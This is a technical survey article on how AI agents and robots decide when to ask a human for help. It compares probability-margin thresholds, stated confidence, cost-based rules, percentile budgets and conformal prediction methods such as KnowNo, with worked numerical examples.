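A vision-language-action model has several margins at each step, which *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (Valle, Lu and colleagues, 2025) averages into a "prediction confidence score". The average doesn't show which part of the action is uncertain. A robot with a margin of 0.9 on six parts of a movement and 0.05 on the gripper scores 0.78, the same as a robot with a margin of 0.78 on all seven.

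Valle and colleagues tested this score alongside the maximum probability, entropy, another measure of spread and four measures of jerky or unstable movement. Three experts rated the quality of 908 successful runs by three models on four tasks. Many of these runs were poor, with collisions, dropped objects or repeated attempts. Several of the measures had a moderate to strong correlation with the experts' ratings, and some could also help tell good runs from failed ones. This is encouraging for monitoring, but a clumsy success doesn't necessarily mean the robot should have asked for help.

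Some of these robots produce their final movements by refining a rough movement to remove noise, rather than by choosing from a list of tokens. Valle and colleagues took the token probabilities from before this refinement, so the finished movement could be more or less certain than the margin suggests. *SentryVLA* (2026) has since used the averaged margin as one of its baselines for judging a robot's reliability.

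Results are less favourable for robots that follow directions, the task on which Chi and colleagues introduced their rule. In *Seek Before You Move*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared the successful and failed parts of journeys by three recent navigation models. They scored each whole action by its length-adjusted probability and took the margin between the top two. Both the margin and the entropy were similar whether the robot was on course or lost. In one example, the landmark for the next turn is outside the camera's view. Nothing the robot can see conflicts with walking straight on, so it continues confidently.

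They trained a robot to look left, ahead and right before moving when it needs more evidence. Whenever the robot chose to look during training, the simulator also ran a copy that moved on without looking, and the robot earned a reward based on the difference in their progress. This difference directly measures whether more information would lead to a better next move, while the margin is only indirect evidence of that. The trained robot's success rate was 12.7% higher than the original model's on one set of directions and 7.5% higher on another.

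Looking at more than one step may also help. When Zollo and Zemel averaged a robot's confidence over all the steps so far, calibration generally got worse, but failed runs became easier to tell apart from successful ones. That tradeoff could suit a rule that compares a score with a threshold.

### Stated confidence, repeated samples and entropy over a step

A developer without access to token probabilities can prompt the model to state its confidence. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) includes a prompt that requests the model's two best guesses and a probability for each. Subtracting the lower probability from the higher gives a stated margin. This margin avoids the problem of probability being split among different wordings of the same answer, provided the two guesses differ in meaning.

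Stated confidence can be too uniform to be useful. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo gave a confidence of 100 to every answer on a test of logical fallacies. On the other tests, stated confidence was only weakly related to token probability. The models were also right much less often than their token probabilities implied, except when those probabilities were above 0.99999. Even when an answer had a probability of about 0.9, the models often changed it when simply asked to think again.

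Agreement among repeated samples, which Nakkiran and colleagues used as their measure of confidence, also works without token probabilities, but it takes more calls to the model. Ten samples at each of 30 steps require 300 calls instead of 30, although some methods stop sampling once the answers agree. The samples can also agree on a wrong answer, as in Wang and Zhou's example of the glasses, where most of the continuations they show gave $60.

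Entropy over a whole step takes less computation because it needs only one pass. In *ExpSeek*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) average the entropy of every token that a web-searching agent writes in a step, including its reasoning. When the average is high, a second model supplies advice drawn from earlier failures. They found that a randomly chosen wrong step had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 62% of the time for intermediate steps and 72% of the time for final answers, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that is exploring sensibly can have high entropy without being wrong.

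The advice helped more on final answers, where the signal was better, than on intermediate steps. An eight-billion-parameter agent averaged 32.2% across four benchmarks without advice, 36.6% with advice only on intermediate steps, 39.1% with advice only on final answers, and 41.5% with both.

### Uncertainty about the action or about the request

A shopping agent may be unsure because many shirts match a detailed request, or because the user asked for "a shirt" without giving a size or colour. A single confidence score can be low in both cases, but only the second clearly calls for a question to the user. Matsnev's agents therefore report two numbers at each step: action confidence, which is how likely the next action is to help, and request uncertainty. Request uncertainty is 0 when the request is complete, 0.5 when the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 when essential details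 are missing. The agent must ask for clarification when request uncertainty reaches a threshold, normally 0.5.

To test this, Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two simulated environments, an online shop and a household. Shopping requests lost details such as colour and material, and household requests lost either the object or its destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the original and carried on. Five language models attempted about 100 tasks in each environment with each of three prompts. Under one prompt, the agent had to give a single confidence score. Under another, its past scores were also kept in its memory. Under the third, it had to give the two separate numbers.

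Matsnev scored the decisions about whether to ask by F1, which combines the share of questions that were justified with the share of incomplete requests that prompted a question. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Shop: single score | Shop: two numbers | Household: single score | Household: two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
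| GLM-4.7 | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

Separating the two kinds of uncertainty improved nine of the ten results. On average, F1 in the household was 73% higher than with a single score and 36% higher than with a single score kept in memory.

The absolute F1 scores are less impressive. Half the requests were incomplete, so an agent that asked about every request would have an F1 of about 0.67. The two-number prompt averaged 0.68 in the household and only 0.46 in the shop. GPT-OSS-120B asked about a quarter of the incomplete shopping requests, but its reported precision implies that it also asked about more than three-quarters of the complete ones.

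Matsnev also tried three thresholds on request uncertainty:

| Threshold | Average F1, shop | Average F1, household |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.464 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.68 |
| 0.75 | 0.291 | 0.50 |

No threshold was best for every model. In the household, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 cut the share of incomplete requests that GPT-5.1 asked about from 62% to 4%, while DeepSeek-v3.2 got its best result at 0.75. In the shop, DeepSeek-v3.2 asked about more of the incomplete requests at 0.5 than at 0.25. A higher threshold cannot increase the number of questions if the scores stay the same, so the scores must have changed, possibly because the prompt includes the threshold.

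All five models were overconfident with every prompt and in every environment. GPT-5.1's expected calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66, but in some environments its stated confidence still separated successful tasks from failed ones well. With the single-score prompt, a successful task had higher final confidence than a failed one 86% of the time in the ordinary shop and 85% of the time in the ordinary household. On a set of tasks on realistic websites, the figure was 42%, slightly worse than guessing.

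Some confidence rankings looked good largely because failed tasks took more steps. The geometric mean of the confidence at every step separated successful household tasks from failed ones 90% to 96% of the time. When Matsnev replaced every confidence score with a random number, it still separated them 92% to 94% of the time. The geometric mean of many random numbers tends to be lower than that of a few, so the longer, failed tasks tended to score lower. Anyone who combines margins over a long task should run the same check.

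Requesting more scores may also distract the agent from its work. Average success fell from 28.6% with the single score to 27.8% with memory and 27.0% with two numbers. Differences that small could be due to chance, but GPT-5.1's success on the realistic websites fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. Matsnev suggests training models to recognise the two kinds of uncertainty instead of asking about them in a prompt. Yuan and colleagues (2026), whom Zollo and Zemel cite, make a related distinction for robots. A separate checker decides whether the robot should act, ask the user a question or request help with the movement.

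### Asking for help at a guaranteed loss

Even an agent that knows when it is unsure may ask at the wrong times if it ignores what the help is worth. You and colleagues gave seven open-weight models 2,291 multiple-choice questions, each with an option to consult an expert. A correct answer earned one point, whether it came from the model or the expert. Consulting the expert incurred a fixed fee and a charge for waiting. The prompt included these charges and the expert's accuracy, which varied across 54 combinations.

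Under Chow's rule for a helper who can be wrong, a model should give up 0.1 points to consult an 80%-accurate expert only when its own chance of being right is below 0.70. You et al. estimated that chance from the probabilities of the answer options in a separate prompt, calibrated with temperature scaling. They counted the model as asking for help when the "consult the expert" token was more probable than any answer token, so the decision was itself a comparison between two probabilities.

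At the highest waiting penalty, 1.5 points, asking for help was always worse than answering alone, because a correct answer from the expert scored at most −0.5 points and a wrong answer without help scored 0. The models still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. In four of the seven models, introducing a penalty of 0.1 points raised the asking rate by 12 to 14 percentage points.

The models asked for help more often when they were less confident. With no penalty for waiting, they asked on 38% to 98% of the questions where they were least confident and on 0% to 52% of those where they were most confident. But the quality of the help hardly affected how often they asked. When the expert's stated accuracy rose from 60% to 95% and asking carried no penalty, the best policy would have asked 42 to 72 percentage points more often. The changes in the models' asking rates ranged from a fall of 4.3 points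 to a rise of 5.6.

Many but not all of the 46 models in a wider test showed this pattern: 16 clearly asked for help more than half the time at the highest charge, and 28 clearly asked more than 5% of the time.

A fixed threshold on the margin also doesn't account for the expert's accuracy. If asking for help carries no penalty, an agent should consult a 60%-accurate expert when its maximum probability is below 0.60 and a 95%-accurate expert when it is below 0.95. On a question with four options, a maximum probability of 0.60 corresponds to a margin between 0.20 and 0.47, depending on how the other options share the remaining probability, and 0.95 corresponds to a margin between 0.90 and 0.93. No single threshold ε suits both experts, even if the margin measures the agent's own uncertainty perfectly.

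Putting the expected scores into the prompt made the models better at choosing the higher-scoring action in a purely numerical exercise, but when three of them received a table of scores alongside real questions, their own answers usually became less accurate. Fine-tuning reduced the points lost to bad decisions by 59% to 87%, but it made the models less consistent between situations where asking had the same expected score.

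In another test, eight models could answer trivia questions themselves or consult a larger model that was right about 64% of the time. A simple program compared each model's calibrated stated confidence with the value of consulting, then chose which answer to use. Its choices earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices.

The program did just as well when it ignored confidence on individual questions and used each model's average accuracy instead. This may be partly because the stated confidence was poor, as one model gave the same confidence for every question. It may also be because the penalty for asking ranged from 0 to 1.5 points in this test, so most of the gain probably came from not asking when the penalty was too high. The margin would be more useful where the penalty is steady and the agent's chance of being right varies widely between decisions.

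## How to choose the threshold

A developer who knows how bad a mistake is compared with asking a question, and who trusts the policy's probabilities, can calculate the threshold ε directly. If the probabilities aren't trustworthy, the developer needs a record of the policy's margins, and preferably of its mistakes too.

### Calculating ε from costs

The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the harm of a mistake and the harm of a question in the same unit, such as seconds of the user's time. Divide the second by the first to get c.
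2. Estimate q, the share of questions that the helper answers wrongly.
3. Set ε to 1 − 2(c + q).

If c is 0.2, as in the earlier example of the wrong turn, and the helper is perfect, then ε is 0.6. When there are only two actions and their probabilities are calibrated, this is Chow's rule, so the robot asks exactly when its chance of a mistake is above 20%.

With four actions, the same threshold goes wrong. These three situations have similar margins, and c is still 0.2:

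| Action probabilities | Margin | Chance of a mistake | Better choice | With ε = 0.6 | With ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.09, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.25 | Ask | Acts | Asks |
| 0.83, 0.15, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.17 | Act | Acts | Asks |
| 0.79, 0.07, 0.07, 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.21 | Ask | Acts | Acts |

No value of ε gives the right decision in all three rows. At ε = 0.6 the robot asks too rarely, though it never asks unnecessarily, because the margin can be below 0.6 only when the top probability is below 0.8. Raising ε to 0.7 corrects the first row, but the robot then asks unnecessarily in the second and still fails to ask in the third.

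These errors add fairly little loss. With four actions and ε = 0.6, the top probability in the worst case is 0.70, so acting has an expected loss of 0.30, compared with 0.20 for asking. With 37 actions, the top probability can be as low as 0.61. A threshold of 0.8 on the maximum probability avoids these errors, provided the probabilities are calibrated.

Poor calibration can do more damage. Suppose a robot with two actions is right only 75% of the time when it gives its choice a probability of 0.9. Its margin is 0.8, so it acts, although its 25% chance of a mistake means it should ask. The formula is reliable only to the extent that the probabilities are accurate in the situations where the robot will work.

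### Fitting ε to a budget

Sometimes the costs are unclear but the helper's patience is not. If the user will answer a question on one step in five, the developer can set ε as follows:

1. Run the policy on familiar tasks and record the margin at every step.
2. Sort the margins from lowest to highest.
3. Set ε at the 20th percentile, the value that 20% of the margins fall below.

If 200 of 1,000 recorded margins are below 0.35, then ε is 0.35. This method needs neither calibrated probabilities nor any record of which actions were right.

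Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds for their CoinRun agent at percentiles of its training scores, using scores such as the maximum probability. In their experiments, a threshold at the *p*th percentile made the agent ask for help very close to *p*% of the time. This makes the number of requests easy to plan for, but the asking rate can't be relied on to reveal failure, since it stayed near *p*% even though the agent was missing most of the coins.

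The robot may ask more or less often in buildings unlike those it was trained in. A building with more forks might have margins below 0.35 on 35% of steps, and the user would get almost twice as many questions as agreed. An overconfident robot might ask less often in an unfamiliar building, even though it needs more help there. The answers also affect how often the robot asks, because they change where it goes. One good answer may get it out of a confusing hallway, while a robot stuck against a wall may ask at every step until its time runs out.

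Recalculating the percentile from recent steps would keep the robot asking for help on about 20% of steps, but it would then ask as often in an easy building as in a hard one. Percentiles also work badly when reinforcement learning has concentrated a policy's probability on its top action. If 90% of the policy's margins are above 0.99, a threshold at the 20th percentile separates margins that differ only in the third decimal place.

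### Testing candidates on a weakened agent

A percentile determines how often the agent asks, but not whether the questions are worth asking. A developer can find that out by trying several thresholds and comparing the results, but the new environment and the expert who knows it may not be available until the agent is in use.

Danesh and colleagues built a substitute for both in YRC-Bench. The trained agent plays the expert on its own training tasks, since it has mastered them. A deliberately weakened agent plays the one that needs help. The procedure is:

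1. Train the weakened agent with the same algorithm as the real one, but on fewer tasks.
2. Run it 64 times on the training tasks and record its margins.
3. Take the 0th, 10th, 20th and so on up to the 100th percentile as candidate thresholds.
4. For each candidate, let the weakened agent work with the real agent as its expert, and deduct the penalty for asking.
5. Keep the threshold with the highest average reward.

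Ideally, the weakened agent does as badly on the training tasks as the real agent will do on the new ones, so the developer needs some idea of how the real agent will do there. Danesh and colleagues let the weakened agent earn up to five times what the real agent earned on the new tasks, as long as it earned no more than half of what the real agent earned on the training tasks. They left out environments where they couldn't meet these limits, after finding that the method performed poorly in many of them. In the 19 that remained, choosing the threshold with full knowledge of the test results seldom helped much, but those were the environments that suited the method.

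The method assumes that a lack of practice produces the same kind of mistakes as a change of surroundings. An agent with too little training may well hesitate before its mistakes, and the sweep will then select a threshold that catches hesitation. The fully trained agent that runs past a coin doesn't hesitate, so a threshold chosen this way could do well in the sweep and fail in use. The candidate thresholds are also widely spaced, so someone who can answer only one question in fifty steps would need to try the 1st, 2nd and 5th percentiles as well.

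### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction produces a shortlist of actions in each situation. The developer sets a reliability target by choosing α, the largest acceptable share of situations in which the shortlist omits the right action. The agent acts if the shortlist has exactly one action and asks for help otherwise.

1. Collect n decisions that the policy did not train on and whose right actions are known.
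2. Give each decision a nonconformity score, which is high when the policy's output fits the right action badly. The simplest score is one minus the probability of the right action.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the cut-off.
4. In a new situation, work out the score that each available action would have if it were the right one. Shortlist every action whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

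Here are nine invented decisions. The last column is a second score, based on the margin, which is the highest probability among the *other* actions minus the probability of the right one:

| Probability of the right action | Highest other probability | One minus probability | Margin score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.05 | −0.92 |
| 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.87 |
| 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.78 |
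| 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.19 | −0.69 |
| 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.26 | −0.54 |
| 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.34 | −0.36 |
| 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.48 | −0.11 |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.65 |

With α = 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score in the third column is 0.60. The robot therefore shortlists every action with a probability of at least 0.40. In the room with two doors, both qualify (0.50 and 0.41), so it asks for help. On the landing, only one action qualifies (0.50), so it acts.

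If the new situation comes from the same source as the nine old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions in the combined order. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being among the first eight, in which case the right action is on the shortlist. The policy's probabilities don't need to be calibrated for this to hold, but if they are poor, the shortlists get longer and the robot asks for help more often.

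### KnowNo

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies this method, under the name KnowNo, to robots that plan with a language model. The model writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". Each option is labelled with a letter. The model is asked to pick one, and the conformal procedure uses the probabilities of the five letters to decide which options to keep. If more than one remains, the robot shows the shortlist to a person, who chooses from it or stops the robot if the right step isn't there.

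If the score is one minus the probability, KnowNo keeps a second option exactly when the second-highest probability, p₂, reaches the cut-off. Its rule is therefore mostly a threshold on p₂. That suits a robot that offers a choice, since p₂ is the gain from an either-or question. Unlike the cost rule, KnowNo sets its cut-off from a target for reliability, whatever a question costs.

In one test, Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, which the robot knew only in part. They aimed for the plan to be right in 75% of trials. The simpler rule adds options to the shortlist, most probable first, until their total probability passes a set level. They tuned that level so that both methods produced equally good plans.

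| Method | Tasks completed | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| Total-probability rule | 72% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asks | 38% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo needed fewer questions for the same result, but the robot still asked for help on more than half its steps, so it was not very independent. Ren and colleagues did not compare KnowNo with a threshold on the margin or with asking at random.

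GPT-3.5, which was also tested, tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content. In a kitchen task the guarantee still held, with the share of correct plans meeting the 85% target, but the robot would have asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with the usual model.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that more shortlists contain a single action. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) attributes overly long shortlists to overconfident models, and has the model first list what the user might want and estimate how likely each possibility is. Combining these estimates before the conformal step reduced requests for help.

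### Conformal thresholds for the margin

With the margin score, conformal prediction becomes a way of choosing ε. The runner-up's score is the top probability minus its own, which is the margin itself. So the runner-up survives whenever the margin is no higher than the cut-off. In the table above, the eighth margin score is 0.15, and the robot should ask when its margin is 0.15 or less. (If the cut-off is negative, the policy's first choice was right often enough in the calibration set to meet the target without any questions.)

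The two scores sometimes give different results. If the top two probabilities are 0.58 and 0.41, both actions pass the 0.40 cut-off and the robot asks, but under the margin rule it acts because the margin is 0.17. If four actions have probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.23 and 0.22, none reaches 0.40 and the cut-off gives an empty shortlist, while the margin score puts all four on the list. The main weakness of one minus the probability, as *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes, is that it ignores how the remaining probability is spread.

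The choice of score can affect how many questions the policy asks. Work from 2017 on neural networks found that the margin score gave more shortlists with a single label, while one minus the probability gave shorter lists on average. Aleksandrova and Chertov (2021) repeated the comparison with eight kinds of classifier on 16 datasets in *How Nonconformity Functions and Difficulty of Datasets Impact the Efficiency*. The pattern held in most cases, but the choice of score made no difference where the classifier was already very accurate.

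An agent asks whenever the shortlist does not have exactly one action, so this favours the margin for deciding when to ask. Ren and colleagues suggest aiming for more single-action shortlists to reduce interruptions. One minus the probability may be better for deciding what to show the person, because it keeps the list short.

Aleksandrova and Chertov combine the two scores by running the margin score at half the permitted miss rate and using its answer when it alone gives a single label. The combination did at least as well as one minus the probability in every test, but only experiments support its reliability, since the proof doesn't cover it. *The Penalized Inverse Probability Measure for Conformal Classification* (2024) proposes a single score that lies between the two.

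### What the guarantee covers

A guarantee of 80% is an average over all situations, so the right action might be on the shortlist 95% of the time in corridors and 50% of the time at bedroom doors.

It is also an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, gives the formula for how much the true rate varies between sets. With nine decisions and α = 0.2, there is about a 20% chance that the true rate is below 70%. With 400 decisions, the rate is usually within two percentage points of the target. Ren and colleagues used 400 and tightened the cut-off slightly to be 99% sure of meeting the target with the set they had. Labelling the examples took them an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for longer tasks.

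The guarantee doesn't limit the error rate among the decisions the agent makes alone. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) point out in *Classification with Reject Option* that earlier work got this wrong. When there are only two actions, a shortlist with both always includes the right one, so all the misses fall on the other shortlists. Suppose α is 0.10, no shortlist is empty and 40% of them have one action. The agent is then wrong in 0.10/0.40, or 25%, of the decisions it makes alone. To keep that rate to at most 10%, α divided by the share of one-action shortlists has to be at most 0.10.

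The steps of a long task depend on each other, so calibration that treats each step as a separate example can miss its target. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) showed this for robots that follow directions. With a target of 90%, one policy's shortlists contained the right action on only 85% of steps in unseen buildings. KnowNo avoids this problem by giving each task a single score, based on the step where the right action had the lowest probability. *ENCP* does something similar for journeys of any length, after adjusting each step's score for the policy's confidence. This raised the 85% to 96.5%, but the average shortlist grew from 2.6 actions to 6.7.

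With shortlists that long, asking whenever there is more than one action is expensive. Feliren and colleagues therefore tried larger limits, with an oracle that always named the right action:

| The robot asks when the shortlist has | Steps with a question | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| (never asks) | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 actions | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 actions | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 action | 68.7% | 98.8% |

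Returns diminish here, unlike with Chi and colleagues' robot, partly because success can't exceed 100%. The maximum shortlist length is another threshold that someone has to choose, and the guarantee doesn't cover it. This work uses the gap between the top two probabilities only as one of six inputs to a small network that adjusts the scores. With that network, the shortlists were longer but no more likely to include the right action.

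Several things break the guarantee, most importantly a change of surroundings. Feliren and colleagues calibrated in familiar buildings and tested in new ones, and the share of journeys with the right action on every shortlist fell below the target in all but one of the policy-dataset combinations they report. Asking for help also changes the route, so a calibration on unassisted journeys doesn't strictly apply to assisted ones.

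The helper's accuracy also matters. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) criticises KnowNo for assuming that the user always answers correctly. A correct plan can also fail in execution. In KnowNo's kitchen test, 87% of the plans were correct, but the robot completed 76% of the tasks.

### Thresholds that vary

A single ε applies the same threshold to every choice, but a policy may be reliable at small margins for some actions and unreliable at large margins for others. Chernova and Veloso illustrated this by plotting demonstrations of two actions as points. In one case, the points for the two actions were completely separate, so the classifier made no mistakes, but a fixed threshold still marked 28% of them as doubtful. In another, the points overlapped, and the threshold was too low to mark the overlapping region as doubtful.

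Their driving agent sets a separate threshold for each decision boundary, the border of a region where the classifier predicts a particular action. The threshold is the agent's average confidence on the held-out demonstrations it misclassifies at that boundary, and the agent recalculates it as new demonstrations come in. The agent also asks for help when the distance from its situation to the nearest demonstration is more than three times the usual distance between demonstrations, since a classifier can be very confident in a region where it has no training data.

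| Who chose the demonstrations | Demonstrations needed | Time spent in collisions |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| The agent, with one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| The agent, with separate thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| The agent, with separate thresholds, plus the teacher's corrections | 703 | 0% |

Separate thresholds halved the number of demonstrations compared with a fixed threshold, even though Chernova and Veloso had picked the best fixed one by hand from several trials. No threshold catches mistakes that the policy makes confidently. As the last row shows, the collisions disappeared only when the teacher could step in without being asked.

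The same idea works for margins. If the robot's mistaken choices of "left" had margins of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40, the threshold for "left" would be their average, 0.20. The robot would still not ask for help in the third case. Using the highest margin as the threshold would catch that mistake, but the robot would ask more questions. With so few mistakes per action, one unusual case can change the threshold a lot, and an action with no recorded mistakes gets a threshold of zero.

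A threshold estimated from limited data is uncertain. In *ExpSeek*, Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts the chance that a web-searching agent's step is wrong from the step's entropy, and took the entropy at which that chance is 50%. They repeated this on 1,000 random resamples of the data (bootstrapping) and kept the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. The agent never gets advice below this range and always gets it above. Within the range, the probability of advice rises linearly from 0 to 1. For the smaller agent's intermediate steps the range was 0.314 to 0.413, so the agent gets advice 36% of the time at a step with an entropy of 0.35. For a larger model from the same family the range was 0.877 to 1.384, so a threshold copied from one model to the other would not have worked.

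The same kind of curve, fitted to margins, gives ε without assuming calibrated probabilities, but a 50% chance of a mistake is usually the wrong point at which to set it. By Chow's rule, 50% is right only if asking a question is half as bad as making a mistake. Suppose the chance of a mistake at margin m is 1/(1 + exp(4m)). This is 50% at a margin of zero, so an agent using 50% would never ask. If a question is one fifth as bad as a mistake, the agent should ask when the chance of a mistake is above 20%, which gives ε = 0.35.

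*Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) varies the threshold with the difficulty of the action. A small model proposes each action, such as clicking or typing, and a large model takes over if the small model's confidence, averaged over its output tokens, is below the threshold. The threshold rises from 0.80 for easy actions, such as clicking a large "Submit" button, to 0.92 for hard ones, such as finding a small icon in a crowded toolbar. Risky actions, such as "Delete All", go straight to the large model.

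If confidence were calibrated, difficulty alone would be no reason to change the threshold, because hard actions would already have lower confidence. A stricter threshold makes sense if the small model is overconfident on hard actions or if the large model's advantage is greatest there. Liu and colleagues project savings of 52% to 78% but did not measure them on computer-use tasks. Their most favourable projection includes an accuracy of 42.8%, but accuracy could not exceed 39%, because the small model gets 29% of the test actions right and only 10% go to the large model.

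### A worked choice

Suppose a household robot has made 200 decisions while its owner noted which ones were wrong. A question again costs 0.2 of a mistake. The owner gives a wrong answer 5% of the time, so each question has an expected cost of 0.25 mistakes. Here is the (invented) record:

| Margin | Decisions | Mistakes | Mistake rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 20 | 8 | 40% |
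| 0.2 to 0.4 | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 60 | 3 | 5% |

A question is worth its cost where the mistake rate is above 25%, which points to ε = 0.4. (The formula for two calibrated actions would have given 0.5.) To check this, add up the cost of each candidate and compare it with asking the same number of questions at random:

| ε | Questions | Mistakes when acting alone | Total cost | Total cost with random questions |
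|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 30 | 35.0 | 41.0 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 22 | 32.0 | 42.0 |
| 0.4 | 70 | 13 | 30.5 | 43.5 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 7 | 32.0 | 45.0 |
| 0.8 | 140 | 3 | 38.0 | 47.0 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

For example, at ε = 0.4 the robot asks 70 questions, which count 0.25 each, and makes 13 mistakes when it acts without asking, which count 1 each. The total is 17.5 + 13 = 30.5, the lowest in the table. If the owner will tolerate only 20 questions, ε has to be 0.1.

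The margin clearly beats random asking in this record. It catches 27 of the 40 mistakes, while 70 random questions would catch 14 on average, give or take about three. Random asking is worse than never asking, because the average decision has only a 20% chance of being wrong. But 200 decisions are too few to show that 0.4 is better than nearby thresholds. Two more mistakes among the decisions with margins between 0.4 and 0.6 would have made 0.6 as good as 0.4. The owner might reasonably pick 0.2 and answer 30 fewer questions, though the cost would rise by the equivalent of 1.5 mistakes.

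The same record can also be used to test the maximum probability or the entropy. Whichever score gives the lowest total should then be tested on new decisions, because the best of many candidates tends to look slightly better than it is.

The last check has to use whole tasks, because the table treats each decision separately. The owner could have the robot run some errands with ε = 0.4 and others asking at random on 35% of steps, then compare the total time lost. In the test with the moved coin, asking at random did better than using the threshold.
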